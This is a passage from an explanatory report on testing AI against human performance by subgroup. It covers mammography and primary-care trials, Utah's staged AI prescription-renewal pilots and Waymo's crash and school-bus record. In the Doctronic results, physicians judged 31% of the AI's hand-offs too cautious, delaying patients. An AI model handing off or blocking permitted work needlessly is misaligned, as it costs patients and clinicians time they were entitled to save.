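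The interval cancer rate is even harder to break down by subgroup. Suppose a quarter of the interval cancers fell in one density category, about 20 in one group and 23 in the other. The ratio of the rates would again be 0.88, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.6, far beyond the 20% margin. At that ratio, a subgroup needs about 80 interval cancers in each group for the confidence interval to stay within the margin, and the whole trial had 82 and 93. To get that many in a subgroup with a tenth of the interval cancers, the researchers would have had to screen about a million women.

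### Tests for interaction

It is tempting to conclude from the table that AI support helps with invasive cancers and not with in-situ ones, because only the invasive result is statistically significant. That doesn't follow. The in-situ result may have fallen short only because there were so few cases. To find out whether the effect of the AI really differs between two subgroups, researchers compare the two effects directly, in a *test for interaction*:

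z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the AI's advantages in the two subgroups, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, which measure how far each advantage is likely to be off by chance. A z above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

For invasive and in-situ cancers, the advantages are 7.3 and −1.2 points and the standard errors are about 3.4 and 5.2, so

z = 8.5 / 6.2 = 1.4

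A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the AI helped equally with both types. MASAI is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the AI helps less with in-situ cancers.

Tests for interaction have little power. If a trial has two equal subgroups, each subgroup's effect has twice the variance of the overall effect, and the difference between the two effects has four times the variance. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Most trials are only just large enough to detect the overall effect, so they usually find "no significant interaction" even when one exists.

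For automation, what matters is subdomain superiority or non-inferiority, and both depend on the result within each subgroup. A test for interaction measures only whether the effect differs between subgroups. If AI support raised sensitivity by 12 points in younger women and 4 in older women, there would be an interaction even though the AI helped both groups. There would be no interaction if it lowered sensitivity by 2 points in both groups, although it would harm both.

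Age and breast density are more useful subgroups than cancer type for deciding where to use the AI. A clinic knows a woman's age before it reads her mammogram and can measure density from the image, but it learns the cancer type only after a biopsy. Comparisons by age or density also keep the benefit of randomisation because the AI can't change either, while comparisons by cancer type lose some of it because the AI affects which cancers doctors find.

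### What MASAI did not test

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it. It could not show whether the AI alone would have been better than a radiologist in any subgroup. It also could not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking suspicious areas.

How well an AI performs with a doctor can be a poor guide to how well it performs alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The doctors seem to have made little use of good advice. In mammography, the combined results could instead overstate how well the AI performs alone, because the radiologists may have corrected its mistakes.

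MASAI tested one AI system on one make of mammography machine at four sites in Sweden. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check the results for those subgroups. These limits matter because the performance of mammography systems varies so much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

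The trial was also slow. It enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its final results came out in January 2026, by which time a clinic might be considering a newer version of the software. Testing a new version on archived cases can show whether it is at least as accurate as the old one, but not how radiologists will respond to it.

Some of the missing evidence may still come from the same women. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the AI on the mammograms of the women who had standard reading. The team can then compare the two groups separately for low and high risk scores. That would be the most useful subgroup analysis for a hospital that wants to give the low-risk mammograms to the AI, because the hospital would use the AI's own score to choose them.

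### An AI tool for clinicians in Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that covered the whole range of primary care, rather than a narrow task like mammography, at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own, typed their notes as usual. AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officers could ignore.

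NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a later case in which an officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without the tool. If they had randomised patients, an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient might have remembered it with the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. A panel of doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the patient's officer had used the tool.

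Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), though this difference could have been due to chance.

The two comparisons point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw an officer without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics, not just the effect of the tool. The mix of cases had the same effect at the specialist hospital in the worked example.

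Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their tests for interaction found no differences in the tool's effect by age, by time of day, between weekdays and weekends, or between patients with and without certain conditions that the trial tracked closely. But only 356 patients came at night, and at the trial's overall failure rate they would have had about seven treatment failures across both groups. With so few, the test would probably not have detected a doubling of the risk at night.

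The results for particular conditions can be misread in two ways. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17.4% started treatment when the officer had the tool, compared with 23.5% when the officer did not. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.37 to 1.23, so there could still be a serious weakness there. Officers with the tool also classified significantly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine such comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest a harmless explanation, that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes.

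Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalised, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence", because the trial had no non-inferiority margin for safety. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

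The trial did find clear improvements in the officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000. As in MASAI, the outcome depended on what people did with the AI's advice. GPT-4o is also now well behind the best models.

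### Trials in which AI handled cases alone

A trial in Spain went further than MASAI by letting the same AI system, Transpara, clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist (Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). The trial was not randomised. The mammograms of all 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard way. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk cases, about two thirds of the total, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

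| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |

In this paired design, radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI cleared, so the researchers could see which cancers people found that the AI would have missed. This is an advantage over randomisation. But each woman received only one course of care, so the trial cannot compare later outcomes under each process, as MASAI could by counting interval cancers.

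The process with AI found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, which is close to the usual ratio in standard reading. The recall rate still failed the trial's non-inferiority test. *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, nevertheless describes the reduced workload as having no negative clinical implications.

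The results also differed by type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 1.3% more of the women. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, both rates stayed about the same. The workload fell by more than 60% with each type. Dividing the work by image type is practical because a clinic knows which type it is taking.

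ScreenPoint estimates that more than 99.8% of the women whose mammograms Transpara rated low-risk in MASAI did not have cancer. More than 99% of all the women in the trial had no known cancer, so this estimate is less impressive than it sounds. The company notes that neither its clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader.

A clinic could randomly assign low-risk mammograms to the AI alone or to a radiologist and then count the interval cancers in each group. If the two were equally good, a trial with MASAI's 20% margin would need about 630 interval cancers per group to have a 90% chance of passing. At MASAI's interval cancer rate under standard reading, that would require about 360,000 women per group, and more if interval cancers are rarer among women with low-risk mammograms.

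## Pilots that grant permission in stages

Testing an AI system working without supervision in every part of a job could require hundreds of thousands of patients. A regulator can instead let the system start with a few cases, have a person check each one, and reduce the checking as results come in. Utah is doing this with drug prescriptions. Its agreements with companies are public and set out which drugs and patients an AI may handle and what has to happen before doctors stop checking its decisions in advance.

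State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's AI office grants such waivers to one company at a time, for up to 12 months before any extension, and only if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

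### Doctronic's agreement

The first prescribing pilot lets a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the patient to a physician. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

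The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. It excludes controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed two drugs, leaving 190.

The pilot has three phases:

1. A Utah physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
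2. The AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
3. Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, but the state later changed that rule. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, while Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reported 250 in total.

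### How finely to divide the drugs

The change matters because 250 cases spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug. Under the old rule, the AI could have gained permission to renew blood thinners by successfully renewing blood-pressure pills, even if no physician had ever seen it handle a blood thinner.

If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement, the AI now needs 2,250 checked renewals, 250 per class, to complete the first phase in all of them. The classes are still broad. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 drugs, so 250 renewals would average about six per drug, with fewer for the rarer ones. The class for inflammation and pain includes asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and prednisone, whose dangers have little in common.

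Doctors in Utah raised concerns about particular drugs, and the state responded with narrower rules. The table shows the conditions proposed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and pass the case to a physician if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and regular reviews after that |
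| Prednisone and other steroids | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

This is the closest the Utah pilots come to making a separate decision for each subdomain. Each condition addresses a particular way a patient could be harmed, and most are fixed hand-off rules that a pharmacist could check.

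The memo's list also has gaps. It omits ticagrelor, another drug that makes bleeding more likely, and several of the diuretics, though all of these are in Doctronic's agreement. The office says the original list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it now proposes laboratory tests for four drugs on that list. A partition built from complaints covers only what somebody thought to complain about, and the lists that radiologists draw up when they complete a schema have a similar limit.

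### Legion Health and the acne pilot

Utah's second prescribing agreement is narrower and has explicit pass marks. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, may use AI to renew maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not controlled drugs, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) or antipsychotics. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable and not have been hospitalized for psychiatric care in the past year.

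The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also lists the pilots' *hard stops*, or conditions that force the AI to hand the patient to a person. They include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. On 2 December 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) still described the pilot as planned for this year, so it may have no results for some time.

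In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), they cover first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than renewals because the AI assesses the patient and chooses a treatment. The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

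| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's work | Renewing 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnosing acne and prescribing skin treatments |
| Checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | One physician, for 250 requests | Two independent physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
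| Physician agreement needed to advance | Measured, but no pass mark in the signed agreement | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
| Next stage | Review of every renewal for 1,000 patients | Review of 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly reviews |
| Long-term checks | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random samples | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's pass mark for agreement is the lowest explicit figure among the three companies, even though its AI has the hardest job. The low mark is defensible because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, and a poor choice rarely does lasting harm. The separate rule about hard stops is a good idea because it prevents hundreds of correct but easy prescriptions from making up for one that a pregnant patient should not have been given.

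But the rule is weaker than it looks if few patients trigger a hard stop. Suppose that 300 patients use the service, 10 of them should be turned away, and the AI catches all 10. That result would still be compatible with an AI that misses up to about 26% of such patients. The company could cheaply test the AI on hundreds of invented patients with hard stops, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing.

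The state also has rules for returning a pilot to an earlier stage. A severe adverse event or critical failure in the acne pilot must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription.

### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026, and Utah published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. These patients could still get the drug, although some accounts treat their cases as refusals.

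Multiplying these figures gives each outcome as a share of all requests.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66% | 6% (wanted more information) |
| AI handed over the case | 19% | 9% (too cautious) |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, but in more than half of the disagreements the AI was too careful, which takes up a physician's time and delays the patient. The 6% matter more for safety, because in the second phase such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

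A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes. But this way of counting favours the AI, because nobody asked for a second opinion when the first physician approved. If both physicians had reviewed every renewal and were equally strict, each would have objected to 9%, including 3% that both objected to, and only 85% would have had approval from both.

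On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first agreed with the AI. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, which reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This could mean that the AI's decisions were about as good as a physician's, or that physicians find many renewals hard to judge.

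These results are encouraging for an early pilot, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. Results for each medication group would be especially useful, since a 91% average could include 97% for cholesterol drugs and 70% for blood thinners.

The results may also go out of date quickly. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The extra cases would be ones the system now treats as doubtful, so agreement on them could well be lower than 91%, and the company would need to measure agreement again.

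In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. Serious harm from a renewal should be rare, so a few months without an incident prove little. Even 250 renewals without a serious incident would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

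### What an agreement rate can prove

To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the true disagreement rate could be from about 0.4% to 4%. To exceed 99% agreement on the next 1,000 requests, the AI can have at most nine disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.7%. The table shows how likely an AI is to pass.

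| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

Together, the two stages are a strict test of the AI's average performance, but the first stage alone is not. It is also the only stage in which physicians can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug. If a physician would question 2% of an AI's renewals on average, the AI has a 44% chance of reaching the second stage, where about 20 patients would receive such renewals.

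The stages are much less strict about any one drug. Suppose a drug makes up 4% of Legion's renewals, and physicians would reject one in five of the AI's decisions about that drug but none of its others. They would then reject only 0.8% of its decisions overall, and the AI would pass both stages about two-thirds of the time.

As in the heart-failure comparison described earlier, agreement with doctors cannot show that an AI is better than they are. Suppose doctors are wrong about 5% of renewals. An AI that makes exactly the same mistakes agrees with them on every renewal. An AI that is wrong about 2%, all of them renewals that the doctors get right, disagrees with them on 7% and fails Legion's test, even though it is the better prescriber.

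A high agreement rate can support non-inferiority, however. If every renewal decision is either right or wrong, then

AI's error rate ≤ physicians' error rate + rate of disagreement

because the AI can make an error that the physicians avoid only where the two disagree. A true disagreement rate of 2% therefore guarantees that the AI is at most two percentage points worse. Whether that is good enough depends on how often physicians make mistakes. If they wrongly renew 1% of prescriptions, the AI could be wrong three times as often and still stay within the limit.

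Even this guarantee holds only if physicians decide independently of the AI, which is doubtful in Utah for two reasons. First, they check a decision the AI has already made, and busy people often accept a computer's suggestion. Second, they rely largely on information the AI collected. If that information leaves out a patient's new kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both approve a dangerous renewal, and their agreement would count in the AI's favour.

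A better test would have physicians use patients' full medical records to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. A panel could then judge the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the AI.

### The objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

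The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about side effects, interactions and allergies in every phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to help review the data, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

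The reply is convincing about the first phase but less so about the later phases, when the AI will renew prescriptions before any physician looks at them. The board was mainly worried about those later phases.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took up that point in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently, and that the renewals physicians questioned show why physicians need to stay involved. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It wants the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

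The college is right about agreement rates, for the reasons above. But it also holds that AI should complement physicians and never replace their judgement. Better results from Utah might not change this view, because it is a principle about who should make decisions.

The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes occasional after the early cases. A calculation supports this concern for rare drugs. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, 10 of them for one uncommon drug, and gets two of those 10 wrong. Physicians who review a random 10% of renewals will see about one renewal of that drug a month and one error about every five months. By then, around 10 patients will have received a wrong renewal. Physicians could find the problem much sooner, with no extra work, by reviewing every renewal of uncommon, dangerous drugs and fewer renewals of common, safe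 ones.

The state's best argument is that the human baseline is low. In its memo, the AI office points out that ordinary renewals often go into a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills based only on the record of past prescriptions. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might well do better.

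However, the office concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other information to make up for missing records, such as a conversation or a physical examination, and that missing records matter most in the long-term illnesses that Doctronic treats. It chose to encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment.

Neither side has measured how often clinicians make mistakes with ordinary renewals, and the office acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited. Both sides could be right, because the board describes how renewals should be done and the office describes how they often are done. Utah could settle much of the disagreement by adding a few hundred ordinary renewals from local clinics to the cases that independent reviewers examine, without telling the reviewers which are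 which. The state could then check whether the AI does better than current practice in each medication group.

### American and European rules on subgroups

General rules for medical AI are stricter than Utah about requiring results for separate groups of patients, but less strict about requiring a comparison with people.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that makers of AI devices report performance in relevant patient subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance is not legally binding, although companies that ignore it risk delays. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the comparison is usually with another device. For some programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, the FDA expects a study of doctors reading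 with and without the program, but this tests assisted doctors and not the AI alone.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document each system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. They must also give performance figures for these groups to the organisations that use the system, "when appropriate". These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

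Neither set of rules requires a maker to show that its system is at least as good as people in each subdomain. The European wording also concerns groups of people, which may not match the parts of a job. For example, the maker of a hip-fracture detector could report the detector's accuracy for men, women and every age band without revealing that it misses subtle fractures.

Utah's amended agreement with Doctronic comes closer than either, because physicians must check the AI's decisions in each medication group before it moves on. But it lacks a published pass mark for each group and a measurement of how well physicians do on the same renewals.

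## Records of deployed systems

Once an AI system is working without supervision, its record covers far more cases than a trial or pilot could. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the fullest record in driving. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They crash much less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and the crash figures did not reveal either problem.

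### Making crash reports comparable

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

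That restriction matters because companies that run driverless cars report a larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. The companies must report nearly every incident. Until the rules changed in 2025, even scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, as do a third of those that injure someone.

The researchers started with the reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't real crashes. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They assumed yes if an airbag had gone off, and no if somebody had complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard.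 Waymo's cars were in 89 of those, and in 64 of the 89 the car had no driver.

Some of these judgements could be wrong, but not by enough to reverse the result. The cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the study, and human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance. If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 36% lower than the human rate.

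The results for single cities are much less certain. The table shows them beside more recent figures from Waymo, which compare its cars with human drivers on crashes that injured anyone.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | People's injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
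| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Austin | +4% | −84% | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All cities | −68% | −82% | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Austin's 4% increase is almost certainly noise, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. If the figure came from three crashes, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 times the human rate. The cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury crash rate well below the human rate.

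San Francisco is more puzzling because it is the weakest of the three larger cities in the IIHS study but the strongest in Waymo's figures. Both could be right, since the two comparisons cover different years and different kinds of crash. But most of the difference between cities in Waymo's figures comes from the human baseline, because the human crash rate varies more than threefold between them while Waymo's varies fairly little. Waymo adjusts that baseline for the areas where its cars drive most, which is sensible because a busy city centre has more crashes than a quiet suburb. The adjustment also means that anyone checking whether San Francisco is a weak subdomain has to examine the human figure as closely as the car's.

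IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, very close to Waymo's 82%. This agreement is reassuring because, without the IIHS figure, the only figures would come from Waymo.

### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divides the crashes in Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than with human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. No type was significantly more frequent, but for the rarer types this is only weak evidence that Waymo is no worse than human drivers.

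Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles. The second column shows how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
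| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo's cars do worst on this type relative to their own average, but they still have fewer of these crashes than human drivers do.

In a front-to-rear crash, one car runs into the back of another, so the average car is the rear car in half of its front-to-rear crashes. If Waymo's cars never hit the car in front, but other drivers ran into them as often as into anyone else, their front-to-rear crashes would fall by 50%, which is close to the actual fall of 48%.

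An independent review of the crash reports supports this explanation. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 times when the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. None of the 78 reports describes a Waymo running into the car ahead. However, the reviewers relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions, and a couple of the Waymos hit from behind may have contributed to the crash by braking for no good reason.

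When the cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

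That crash does not count in Waymo's comparison, because nothing touched the Waymo. The exclusion is fair, since police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But the comparison would therefore miss much of the harm from this weakness.

### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible with today's data. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, its overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would be about 23%. Other drivers would then seem to run into Waymo's cars more often than into ordinary ones. Some correction is clearly right, but 32% is a national estimate and the true figure may differ between cities.

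The result also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, points out that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. An average that includes such drivers is the right baseline if driverless cars replace driving in general. If the cars mainly replace taxis, the baseline should be taxi drivers, who may well be safer than average.

The data on other companies are much less complete. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

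Waymo's published comparison also covers only city streets and leaves freeways out of the human baseline, so its 82% reduction cannot show how well the cars drive on freeways.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo breaking this rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. According to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

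In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software update. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The update made the cars worse at one small part of driving, but nothing suggests it made them worse overall.

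Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November to stop its vehicles from illegally passing stopped school buses, and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for such passes, all dated before the fix was complete. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes in Austin since the start of the school year, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

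The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one of the incidents that followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

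The car detected a doubtful case and passed the question to a person, as a hand-off rule should, but the person got it wrong. A test of the software alone would have missed this error, so anyone checking a system that relies on remote staff has to test the staff too.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

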